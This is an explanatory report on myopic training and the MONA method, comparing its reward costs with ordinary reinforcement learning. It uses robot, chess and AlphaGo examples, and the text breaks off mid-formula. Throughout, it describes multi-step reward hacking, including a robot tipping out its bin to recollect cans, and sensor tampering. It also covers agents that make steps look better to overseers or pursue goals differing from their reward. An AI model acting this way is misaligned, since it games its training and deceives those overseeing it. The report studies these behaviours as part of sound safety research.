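# What myopic training costs compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and why superhuman foresight is hard to keep

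## What is myopic training, and how does it differ from ordinary reinforcement learning?

Myopic training is a form of reinforcement learning in which each step taken by an agent (a program that chooses actions) is credited only with its own reward, never with rewards that arrive later. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act, scoring the results with numbers and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning (ordinary RL from here on) credits an action with later rewards as well as its own, so a game-playing program can learn to give up a piece now for a win forty moves later. An agent can also learn to spend its early steps setting up a way to cheat its own scoring.

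Myopic training removes the incentive for long-range cheating, but it also removes the usual way of learning any long-range plan. An overseer (the person, group or AI system that judges the agent's steps during training) can restore some foresight by adding a reward for steps that look useful for later. This report calls that reward approval. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a Google DeepMind method that combines myopic training with approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *MONA* that the agent will not learn strategies that people cannot understand, whether those strategies are harmful or excellent.

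### The basic vocabulary

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, uses the example of a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to base to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low".

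An episode is one self-contained run, such as a working day. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Often a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward one step away is multiplied by γ and a reward two steps away by γ². The value of a state is the expected return if the agent starts there and follows a given policy.

Suppose, with simpler numbers than the textbook's, that the battery is low and four hours of the day remain. Waiting brings in one can an hour. Recharging takes an hour and brings in nothing, but the robot can then search for three hours at three cans an hour. This example leaves out searching on a low battery, which risks the penalty. Without discounting, recharging at once gives a return of 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Waiting an hour and then recharging gives 1 + 0 + 3 + 3 = 7, and waiting all four hours gives 4.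 Recharging is the best first action, although it earns nothing in the first hour.

Ordinary RL can discover this by passing the late reward back one step at a time. Once the robot has learned that a final hour with a charged battery is worth 3, the update for the hour before adds that 3 to the hour's own reward of 3, giving 6, and the update for the hour before that gives 9. The update for recharging then adds its reward of 0 to that 9. Sutton and Barto call these updates backups because they carry value back to a state from the states that follow it. A cruder alternative, the Monte Carlo method, runs the episode to its end and credits each action with the total reward that followed. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most training of large language models works this second way, since their rewards are typically sparse and depend on the outcome.

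### Three objectives side by side

Here sᵢ is the state at step i, aᵢ is the agent's action at that step, r is the reward and T is the last step of the episode. The right-hand column applies each objective to the robot with the low battery.

| Training | What the choice of aᵢ should maximise | Recharge now, against wait now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RL | the expected value of r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … up to step T | 9 against 7 (with γ = 1) |
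| Myopic, no approval | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) | 0 against 1 |
| MONA | rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) | 0 + 8 against 1 + 5 |

The top line is an expectation because both the environment and the policy may involve chance. Setting γ to zero removes every term after the first and leaves the middle line. Sutton and Barto call an agent with a discount factor of zero "myopic". They say it loses nothing if its actions influence only the immediate reward, but that in general taking an immediate reward can cut off access to later ones. With the middle line as its objective, the robot waits all afternoon and ends up with 4 cans.

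In the bottom line, rᴵ is the instantaneous reward, which the environment supplies, and rᴬ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the prospects for the rest of the episode. The 8 and the 5 are the estimates of an overseer who knows roughly how batteries work but slightly underestimates what follows each choice (the true figures are 9 and 6). The robot still learns to recharge, because these errors do not change the ranking of the two actions. An overseer who did not know that batteries run down would approve of both actions equally, and the robot would wait.

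The terms after the first in ordinary RL's objective amount to the value of the next state. MONA's objective therefore has the same form, except that the overseer's forecast replaces the value that training would otherwise learn from experience.

Two further terms, optimisation horizon and step, help describe how myopic a training method is. The optimisation horizon is the number of steps ahead whose rewards can influence how training reinforces a step. It is the whole episode in ordinary RL and one step in MONA, but it can also be set in between. Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, whereas an intermediate horizon can keep a high weight on nearby rewards and gives none to rewards past the cut-off. A step is the agent's behaviour between two points at which it receives a reward or a response from its environment. In one of MONA's coding tasks, the agent could write up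 to 4,096 tokens (words or fragments of words) in a single step.

"Myopic" describes how training assigns credit. Myopic training doesn't limit how far ahead an agent can think within a step, and the agent can still behave in far-sighted ways. Farquhar and colleagues point out, for example, that language models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs.

### Where the foresight comes from

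*MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the paper, distinguishes "foresight-via-optimization" from "foresight-via-reward". Backups and Monte Carlo totals produce the first kind, in which training finds whichever early actions raise the later total, whether or not anybody understands why they do. The second kind arises when the person who sets the reward thinks about the future and gives more reward to steps that seem to help.

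Sutton and Barto warn in their textbook that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, never for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game. The designer should use the reward to specify the goal and leave the method open. MONA departs from this advice by design, putting the overseer's ideas about how to do the task into the reward. The risk is that an overseer who overvalues captures will train a program that overvalues them too. The benefit is predictability. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that the agent will have an incentive to use only strategies that make sense to people, though it may carry them out at a speed and scale no person could match, or come up with a new one and explain why it would work.

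Unlike an ordinary reward, approval may not depend on what actually happened after the step. The overseer can put any amount of effort into the forecast, even a whole research project, and can listen to the agent's explanation of why the step is a good idea, but cannot wait to see what happens. In the office, this means scoring the decision to recharge on general knowledge about batteries. If the overseer instead waited until evening, counted the cans and then scored the afternoon's first decision, the count would influence training on that decision through the overseer's score.

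In the extreme case, such an overseer plays out the full episode, observes the final reward and makes the same calculations as ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues say this version has no benefit. Outcome dependence is the degree to which approval rests on results. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces and extends one of the original experiments, treats it as an open problem how much the protection weakens as outcome dependence grows. One reply in the discussion under the blog post recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, to avoid silly errors. The wording in Farquhar and colleagues' paper is stricter and rules out direct observation of an action's consequences.

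### Reward hacking, and why anyone would accept a cost

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the agent receives a high reward for one undesired action. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent achieves a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are jointly necessary for that return but individually insufficient.

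Suppose the robot's sensor counts any small metal object as a can. Picking up a stapler is then a single-step hack, and myopic training does nothing to prevent it. Now suppose the robot can also tip its bin out in an empty corridor and collect the same cans again. Tipping out the bin earns nothing by itself, but it makes the second collection possible. Under ordinary RL, the reward for the second collection also reinforces the tipping, so the robot learns the trick. Under MONA, the tipping earns only the overseer's estimate of how much cans on a corridor floor will help over the rest of the day, which is presumably low. The overseer does not have to know about the trick or notice it when it happens.

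That last point is the main argument for accepting the drawbacks of myopic training. The usual remedy for reward hacking is to spot the bad behaviour and patch the reward, which fails when nobody can spot it. Ordinary RL can find strategies that experts don't understand. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, its Move 37 looked like a blunder to top players. The reward in Go is exactly right, so a winning strategy is good even if nobody understands it. When the reward is flawed, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands might be brilliant or might be exploiting the flaw, and Farquhar and colleagues do not think people can be relied on to tell which.

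Turning multi-step hacks into single-step ones is progress only under two assumptions, which Farquhar, Lindner and Shah state. The first is that people can evaluate a single action more easily than a long sequence, because a single action leaves less room to tamper with sensors or steer into situations no human has met before. The second is that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous, because one step can do less to the world and is more likely to end in useless behaviour than in a harmful plan. Both assumptions seem reasonable for small steps but become doubtful for large ones. Neither would hold for an agent that could reorganise a company's accounts in one step, so the paper's advice is to keep each step too small to do unacceptable harm.

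Theorem 3.1 of the paper formalizes the difference in incentives. When an agent trained with ordinary RL chooses an action, it has an incentive to control every state and reward from that point to the end of the episode. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action directly produces and the two rewards for that step, instantaneous reward and approval.

In the technical sense used here, an agent has an "incentive to control" a quantity if it could score higher by being able to set that quantity directly. The proof uses a causal influence diagram, a chart with an arrow wherever one quantity affects another. An incentive to control a quantity X exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action through X to a reward that counts in the agent's objective. In ordinary RL, all later rewards count, so such paths run through every later state. MONA leaves later rewards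 out of the objective, and no arrow leads from a later state back to the rewards that remain, so the agent has no incentive to control later states.

The result follows almost directly from how the objective is written, and it is mainly useful as a list of what a MONA agent still has an incentive to control. That list includes approval, so the agent keeps its full incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem also doesn't predict what a trained network will do. An agent may stumble into the set-up for a long hack because the set-up happens to earn reward on its own. It may also have picked up goals that differ from its reward, and reason its way to an action that commits its later self to them. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah trace that worry largely to Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training* and call it reasonable. Their evidence about actual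 training comes from experiments in three small environments, where ordinary RL learned multi-step hacks and MONA did not.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea that an agent could pursue approval instead of outcomes goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*. Christiano imagines a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts his ratings.

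Christiano acknowledged a limitation at the start. An optimal chess agent plays good moves, but Arthur plays moves that Hugh would think good, so the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of the two is less capable. Christiano listed several ways to raise this limit. Hugh could hypothetically think for a very long time, use powerful computers and many assistants, or judge billions of tiny decisions instead of a few large ones. Christiano was "cautiously optimistic" that such agents would generally be as useful as goal-directed ones.

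Christiano's list of aids for Hugh also includes hindsight, which MONA excludes. Christiano was describing a decision rule in which Arthur has to predict a hypothetical rating. MONA is a training procedure in which ratings reinforce behaviour directly, so hindsight would let outcomes influence the reward. Knox and Stone had already shown in 2012 that an agent can optimise human feedback myopically, and later studies found that people often use foresight in their feedback without being asked to. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues proposed "decoupled approval" as a defence against agents that tamper with their rewards. Farquhar and colleagues added three things to this earlier work in the version of MONA they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025: a formal objective, an explicit ban on outcome information and tests on language models.

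### Two things that look similar

Process supervision, which scores each step of an agent's reasoning as well as (or instead of) its final answer, is easy to confuse with MONA. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato and colleagues, distinguished judging the process from judging the outcome. They expected the two to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, since a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. But scoring every step does not determine whether a step is also credited with later scores. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, the process-supervised variant credits each token with the summed scores of its own reasoning step and all later ones. Earlier steps are still rewarded for what follows, so this is ordinary RL with more frequent rewards.

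Summing step scores can itself cause reward hacking. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that adding up step scores in the standard way led a model to write high-scoring passages of thinking without ever solving the problem. They instead credited each step with the lowest of the scores still to come, which made training much more stable. A later score can still change the credit of an earlier step, so the method is not myopic and the result does not test MONA. It does show that identical step scores can produce or suppress hacking depending on how training combines them. Farquhar and colleagues rely on the same fact when they give ordinary RL and MONA the same step-level rewards and vary only how far back those rewards are credited.

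Chatbot training on ratings of single replies is much closer to the myopic end. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a decision problem with a horizon of one, in which the model receives a prompt, gives one reply and gets one score, and the episode ends. The training is myopic if the whole reply counts as one step. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the same training can also be described token by token, and on that description a late score affects the training of early tokens. Unlike MONA, this training doesn't necessarily ask raters to predict how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation.

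Such forecasts are hard to make. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Shani and colleagues trained models on simulated teaching dialogues. Models that learned from feedback on whole conversations significantly outperformed those that learned from feedback on single turns. The researchers suspect this is partly because it is hard to judge how a single reply affects a whole conversation. A language model supplied the preferences, so the result is weak evidence of how well human overseers would have done.

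Developers have meanwhile moved towards longer horizons as they train language models to browse the web, use tools and write software. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a typical episode for such agents at 10 to more than 100 turns, with a single reward for success or failure at the end. In one software-engineering set-up, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. When training spreads the final reward evenly over a failed episode, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

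## Why should a myopically trained agent earn less reward?

Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode. If it finds that policy, no other policy can earn more. This is why Farquhar and colleagues write that a MONA agent will earn less reward than one trained with ordinary RL "almost by definition". Strictly, though, the argument still allows a tie. For example, the office robot whose overseer slightly misjudged the battery still collected all nine cans.

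The argument concerns observed reward, so it doesn't show which agent better does what its designers want. It also assumes that training finds the best policy for the whole episode, which real training seldom does. Nor does it show how large the gap in reward is, which depends largely on how good the approval is. With perfect approval, there would be no gap.

### With perfect approval the gap closes

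Let V(s) be the highest expected total reward that any policy could collect from state s to the end of the episode. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Without discounting,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the expected V of the next state.

The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q. Farquhar and colleagues call approval ideal if it equals the last term, the expected V of the next state. Their Theorem C.3 states that a MONA agent trained on ideal approval is optimal in the original task, in which only the environment's own rewards count. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode:

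1. At the last step nothing follows, so ideal approval is zero. The agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is the best possible choice.
2. One step earlier, the agent maximises its immediate reward plus the expected V of the final state. That sum is Q. Since the agent will act optimally at the last step, it really will collect the V that the overseer forecast.
3. No other policy can do better from this point, because whatever action it takes, it can collect at most that action's Q.
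4. The same reasoning applies to the step before, and so on back to the first.

This restates a standard result. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* includes it in the Bellman optimality equations for episodes of fixed length and leaves the proof as an exercise. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018), a paper on imitation learning, likewise showed that an agent with a perfect estimate of future costs needs to plan only one step ahead.

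The overseer's values don't have to be perfect. Adding the same amount to the approval of every action in a state doesn't change which action gets the most approval, so the overseer can score an action by how much it improves on the current position.

Farquhar and colleagues call the theorem an "existence proof" that MONA can find an optimal policy for any task, given good enough feedback. The theorem doesn't show that anyone can give such feedback. In chess, an overseer who could give ideal approval would know, for every position, whether perfect play wins, so they could already play perfectly by comparing the available moves. Theorem C.4 gives a weaker guarantee for an overseer who knows only how well an expert would do from each state.

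### What a wrong forecast costs

Suppose an agent can choose between a familiar action and a sacrifice. The overseer judges the familiar action correctly but badly underrates the position the sacrifice leads to.

| Action | Reward now | True value of the next state | Overseer's estimate of it | Score under MONA | True total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Sacrifice | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

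Under MONA, the familiar action scores 6 and the sacrifice 3, so the agent learns the familiar action and gives up 4 points of reward. Ordinary RL can start with the same mistaken estimate and correct it. Suppose that each time the agent tries the sacrifice, its estimate moves halfway towards the actual total of 10. After one try the estimate rises from 3 to 6.5, which already beats the familiar action, and after three tries it is above 9.

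A MONA agent might try the sacrifice just as often during training, and the 10 points would follow each time. But myopic training is designed to credit those points only to the later steps that earned them, so it would not use this evidence that the sacrifice works.

An agent trained with ordinary RL has to try the sacrifice and then play well enough to collect the 10. If it gives up a piece and then blunders, it will learn that the sacrifice was bad. So the advantage of ordinary RL depends on exploration and may take many episodes to appear.

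The loss in this example is all or nothing. If the overseer had valued the position after the sacrifice at 6.5 instead of 3, the agent would have chosen the sacrifice and earned the full 10, despite an error of 3.5. At 5.5, the agent would have lost all 4 points. If the overseer had underrated both positions by 7, the errors would have cancelled out and the agent would still have chosen the sacrifice.

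A bound on the loss follows from the same reasoning. Write G(s, a) for the score that MONA gives an action, its immediate reward plus its approval, and suppose that G is never more than ε away from the true Q. Let a be the best action in some state and b the action the agent takes. Then:

- Q(s, a) ≤ G(s, a) + ε, because the score of a is off by at most ε.
- G(s, a) ≤ G(s, b), because the agent picked b.
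- G(s, b) ≤ Q(s, b) + ε, because the score of b is off by at most ε.

Together these give Q(s, a) ≤ Q(s, b) + 2ε. One wrong choice therefore reduces reward by at most 2ε if the agent acts optimally afterwards. If it doesn't, each later step can lose up to another 2ε, so the total loss over T steps is at most 2εT.

In the sacrifice example ε is 7, so the bound for that choice is 14, while the actual loss is 4. Sun and colleagues construct a task where the loss comes much closer to the bound. It amounts to a corridor with two lanes, where the agent loses one point for each step in the lower lane and can change lanes at any time. The true value is 0 in the upper lane and −1 in the lower. If the overseer rates both at about −½, with the lower lane slightly higher, each estimate is off by only about half a point. Yet the agent stays in the lower lane throughout and loses a full point per step,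 which is almost exactly 2ε.

For tasks without a fixed end, the discount factor γ takes the place of T. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if the errors are in the scores of actions, and 2γε/(1 − γ) if they are in the values of states. With γ = 0.99, the bound for actions is 200ε, the same as for an episode of 100 steps. Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss can be misleading, because if a task gives reward only for reaching a goal and discounting is heavy, a policy that never reaches the goal may look almost as good as one that does.

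Singh and Yee were writing about ordinary RL, whose learned value estimates also contain errors, so the bound alone does not favour either method. But further experience can shrink the errors in a learned estimate, while an overseer who underrates sacrifices will keep underrating them unless something other than the agent's results changes the overseer's mind. Random errors are less of a problem than consistent ones, because an agent that meets the same choice many times learns from the average of its approvals.

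The guarantee is weak for long tasks. A software agent that works for 64 turns and gets a single reward of 1 if it succeeds cannot lose more than 1 in total, so a bound of 2 × 64 × ε is informative only if ε is below 1/128. The overseer would have to forecast the chance of success to within 0.8 percentage points at every turn. The actual loss could be much smaller than the bound, since a step loses no reward if the best action is better than every alternative by more than 2ε. But MONA gets good long-range results only if the overseer ranks the important choices correctly, and no general theorem guarantees that.

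The quality of approval can also make a large difference in practice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, agents trained with exact approval behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes, compared with 11.9% for agents trained with the best learned approximation, although the author attributes the gap to very short training runs.

### Judging the email before the reply

Richard Ngo illustrated the loss of evidence with the example of an agent sending an email, in a reply to comments on his 2020 essay against myopic training. Under ordinary RL, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0 and wait. When the response shows whether the email was a good idea, the overseer rewards or penalises the agent, and training applies that score to the earlier decision to send it. Under myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email immediately, which means predicting how the recipient will react.

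In the essay, Ngo gives two similar examples. A speech is easier to judge after the audience has reacted, and a start-up idea is easier to judge after someone has tried it. Under ordinary RL, the overseer only has to recognise a good result. Ngo concludes that the overseer of a competent myopic agent would have to foresee every mechanism the agent ought to use, and so would need to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more.

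He allows for two exceptions. Any method will need forecasts to score a plan that takes decades, because nobody can wait that long for the outcome. Myopic training will also look more competitive if RL turns out to be bad at passing credit back over long stretches of time. But he expected most training to take place in simulation, where waiting for the outcome is easy.

Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, conceded in the same discussion that if people could specify the reward correctly, having to give approval instead would be a significant handicap. But he replied that somebody has to predict the long-term effects of an action, and he did not want to leave this to an agent whose idea of a good effect might differ from ours. The overseer could make these predictions, perhaps with the agent's help.

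Ngo also argued that the two kinds of feedback are more alike than they seem, because any approval function can be turned into an ordinary reward function with the same optimal behaviour. Approval in his sense includes the immediate reward, so it corresponds to G above. The conversion is

R(s, a, s′) = G(s, a) − γ × (the highest G of any action in s′),

where s′ is the next state. An agent trained with ordinary RL on R collects R now and, from s′ onwards, the best total available there. Working backwards from the end of the episode, that best total is the highest G in s′. It cancels the subtracted term and leaves G(s, a), so the agent ranks its actions exactly as the myopic agent does.

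Suppose the overseer underrates the sacrifice beforehand, rating it 3, but sees after the agent makes it that the new position is worth 10. With γ = 1, the converted reward is 3 − 10 = −7 for the sacrifice and 6 − 5 = 1 for the familiar action. The totals are −7 + 10 = 3 and 1 + 5 = 6, so ordinary RL also learns the familiar action. The penalty of 7 exactly cancels the amount by which the overseer had underrated the sacrifice.

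Ngo proposed converting and then going further. An overseer who works with rewards can correct an earlier misjudgement by adding a later reward. Here the overseer would waive the fine, bringing the total reward for the sacrifice to 10, and the agent would learn to make it.

Shah answered that there is no reason to convert approval if you already have it. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a result. Approval makes this unnecessary because each action comes with its final score. The agent could learn those scores by ordinary supervised learning, which fits a model to fixed targets. After the conversion, the agent receives −7 now and 10 later and has to rediscover that they add up to 3, using estimates that change as it learns.

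The two agree on this point, since Ngo also writes that the plain conversion would train worse than the myopic original. All the extra reward comes from the corrections, which let outcomes change the score. They disagree about whether that is safe. An overseer who waives the penalty whenever an outcome looks better than expected will waive it for a brilliant sacrifice, but also for a position that looks good only because the agent has tampered with a sensor.

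### Looking a few steps further

Farquhar and colleagues use the term "M-step myopia" for training with an intermediate optimisation horizon. Training credits each step with its own reward and the rewards of a fixed number of following steps. The overseer's approval at the cut-off stands in for all later rewards.

Suppose the 10 points arrive three steps after the sacrifice. An optimisation horizon of four steps, counting the sacrifice itself, includes them, so the agent can learn to make the sacrifice whatever the overseer thinks of it. With a horizon of three steps, the agent still depends on the overseer's forecast, but the overseer now makes it from much nearer the payoff, where the value of the sacrifice may be easier to see.

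Sun and colleagues calculated how much a k-step horizon can help when the value estimates are off by ε. With one step, the loss can be of the order of γε/(1 − γ). With k steps, it is at most of the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ), because the agent relies on the faulty estimate only at the end of each k-step stretch. For γ = 0.99, ignoring constant factors, these formulas give 99ε for one step, about 9.5ε for ten and about 1.5ε for fifty.

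They also tested the idea on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum and making a one-legged robot hop. The value estimates came from demonstrations by an already trained agent and were fairly crude. On the four tasks with continuous movements, agents with a one-step horizon learned very little, and agents needed a horizon of about 20 to 30% of the episode to perform well. This is discouraging for one-step training with poor value estimates, though a careful human overseer might give better estimates than those fitted to a batch of demonstrations.

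A longer horizon does not always earn more, however. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step counterexample with no approval. The agent chooses between going up and going down at the start, and nothing it does later makes any difference. Going up earns 91 in total and going down earns −91. The following rewards produce the pattern they describe:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total after one step | Total after two | Total after three |
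| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Down | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent with a horizon of one step compares rewards of 1 and −1, goes up and earns 91. With a horizon of two steps it compares −9 and 9, goes down and earns −91. The one-step agent does better only because the choice with the better first reward happens to have the better ending. With a horizon of three steps the agent goes up again. Perfect optimisation over the full episode never earns less than optimisation over a shorter horizon, but a horizon between one step and the full episode can earn less than a shorter one.

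If the overseer's approval correctly forecast what lies beyond the cut-off, agents with any of the three horizons would compare 91 with −91 and go up. The risk of an intermediate horizon therefore comes from a poor forecast. Farquhar and colleagues still consider it a fair rule of thumb that a longer horizon makes a system more powerful and more prone to multi-step reward hacking, and their gridworld experiment broadly fits that rule.

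With intermediate horizons, rewards beyond the cut-off can still affect the agent's behaviour indirectly. If the horizon is two, for example, training credits step 1 with the reward of step 2, but what the agent does at step 2 depends on training that took the reward of step 3 into account. Farquhar and colleagues say this effect is hard to predict, though probably more benign than optimising for those rewards outright.

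### When a shorter horizon earns more

The argument from definition assumes that ordinary RL has, or can learn, an accurate model of what follows from each action. With little data, it may instead find the best policy for a mistaken model of the task. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate a model of their environment from limited data and then plan with it. They let the planner use a smaller discount factor than the task's, which makes it more short-sighted, and evaluated the resulting policy in the real environment with the task's own discount factor.

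Their explanation is that a short horizon prevents overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of a small sample. If the rewards are fixed but the environment's dynamics can vary, a planner with a discount factor of zero has only one possible optimal policy, which takes the highest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). As the discount factor rises, more policies can be optimal and none are ruled out. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them can be optimal when the discount factor is high enough. Having more candidates makes it more likely that one of them looks best by chance.

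Jiang and colleagues express this as a bound on the loss with two parts. The first is the loss from planning less far ahead than the task requires, which falls to zero as the planner's discount factor approaches the true one. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with the planner's discount factor and shrinks as the sample gets larger. The best planning horizon is usually intermediate, and it gets longer with more data.

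The experiments supported this. The researchers generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. On average, the best discount factor for planning was well below 0.99 at every sample size, and it rose with more data. They saw the same pattern in a planner that had an accurate model but could sample only a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward, whether the planner sampled 5,000 or 100,000 futures per move, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

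Later work supports the general picture. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a U-shaped trade-off for three ways of restraining a planner: heavier discounting, more random exploration and simpler policies. Too little or too much restraint hurt performance. When the model is accurate, overfitting is no longer a reason to plan less far ahead. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari examined how much a planner then loses by doing so, and found that the loss depends on features of the task's rewards and state transitions.

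Most of these results are about planners without an overseer, and the best horizon was usually longer than one step. The control experiments by Sun and colleagues are closer to MONA because they combine a limited horizon with outside estimates of value. In one task, agents had to swing up a two-jointed arm within 200 steps and got no reward until they succeeded. Agents with horizons of 50 and 100 steps did significantly better than agents trained with a standard full-horizon method, which rarely found the reward by chance. The limited-horizon agents could use the estimates as a guide before they had ever succeeded.

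An agent with a restricted horizon can earn more reward than one trained with ordinary RL when experience is scarce or rewards are rare. This is most likely to matter where each episode is slow or expensive, and least likely in a game that a computer can play millions of times overnight. This benefit is separate from the one MONA is meant to provide. Farquhar and colleagues point out that overfitting is a failure to generalise, whereas reward hacking can occur even when an agent generalises perfectly. More data will cure overfitting, but it will also help ordinary RL find any flaw in the reward.

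## How did AlphaGo find Move 37, and which kinds of foresight would approval training lose?

A computer can play millions of games of Go, and people want it only to win, so the reward has no flaws for it to exploit. These conditions favor ordinary RL, so whatever approval training loses should be easy to see. Farquhar and colleagues think a program trained with MONA would have struggled to find AlphaGo's Move 37, and might never have found it, because the foresight behind the move surprised people. Whether they are right depends on how good the move was and which part of AlphaGo's training produced it.

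### The second game in Seoul

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones near the edge secure territory quickly, while stones further in have more influence over the centre. Before 2016, professionals generally regarded the third and fourth lines from the edge as the right compromise in the opening.

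AlphaGo played Black against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in the second of their five games on 10 March 2016. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Shoulder hits are common, but players usually make them closer to the edge. AlphaGo played this one on the fifth line, which seemed to give White too much territory along the edge.

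Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, was commentating live. According to one reply in *What was so great about Move 37*, an online discussion, he placed the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, also recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Lee took about 15 minutes to answer it, as Bailey (2017) notes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*

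Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that from about the midway point AlphaGo had predicted that it would win. The American Go E-Journal reported that professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead at that stage. Lee resigned after move 211, nearly five hours into the game. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reports that he said he had never felt he was leading.

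The estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing Move 37 comes from a post that Hassabis wrote for Google just after the match. He says only that it is based on DeepMind's data, but it probably came from the part of AlphaGo that predicts human moves. He gives the same odds in that post for Lee's move 78 in game 4, which won Lee his only game of the match.

The 1 in 10,000 figure only measures how rarely people play a move, and Lee's move 78 shows that a person can still find a rare one. An overseer also has an easier job than a player, since the overseer only has to judge a move that the agent has already proposed. Redmond's reaction is better evidence about approval, because he was looking at move 37 and still thought it was wrong.

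### What stronger programs make of the move

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports how KataGo, a free program much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, would have played the position. KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit, so the move was not a fluke of AlphaGo's training.

Move 37 doesn't seem to have won the game. In *What was so great about Move 37*, KataGo's main developer says that modern programs' evaluations of the position change little over Move 37 and the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options about equally good. But Hassabis calls the move decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

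Both accounts may be correct. A stone can play a large part in the game that follows, even if some other move would have led to a different game with the same chance of winning. How much approval training would lose depends on how much better a move is than the alternatives, and playing a more ordinary move 37 would have barely lowered AlphaGo's chance of winning.

The developer's other remarks suggest a much larger loss. Programs are at their best in quiet positions, which have many plausible moves and no sharp tactics to calculate. Professionals can still occasionally out-calculate the best programs in sharp positions, but nobody beats them through better long-term judgement. Programs also commonly suggest moves that are only slightly better on average than those a professional would consider. If 20 such moves in a game each gain a quarter of a point of territory, together they gain five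 points. The British Go Association put AlphaGo's final lead in game 2 at only "a few points". An overseer who misjudges such moves does little harm each time, but the errors together may lose the agent the game.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. This version combined neural networks (large adjustable functions fitted to examples) with a search through possible sequences of moves.

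The researchers first trained a policy network to imitate strong human players, using 30 million of their moves. The network eventually predicted the player's actual move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program, according to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), a blog post by David Silver and Hassabis.

They then improved a copy of this network through self-play. Let z be +1 if the program won the game and −1 if it lost, and let p(a|s) be the probability that the network gives to move a in position s. After each game, training changed the network's parameters in proportion to

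z × (the gradient of log p(a|s))

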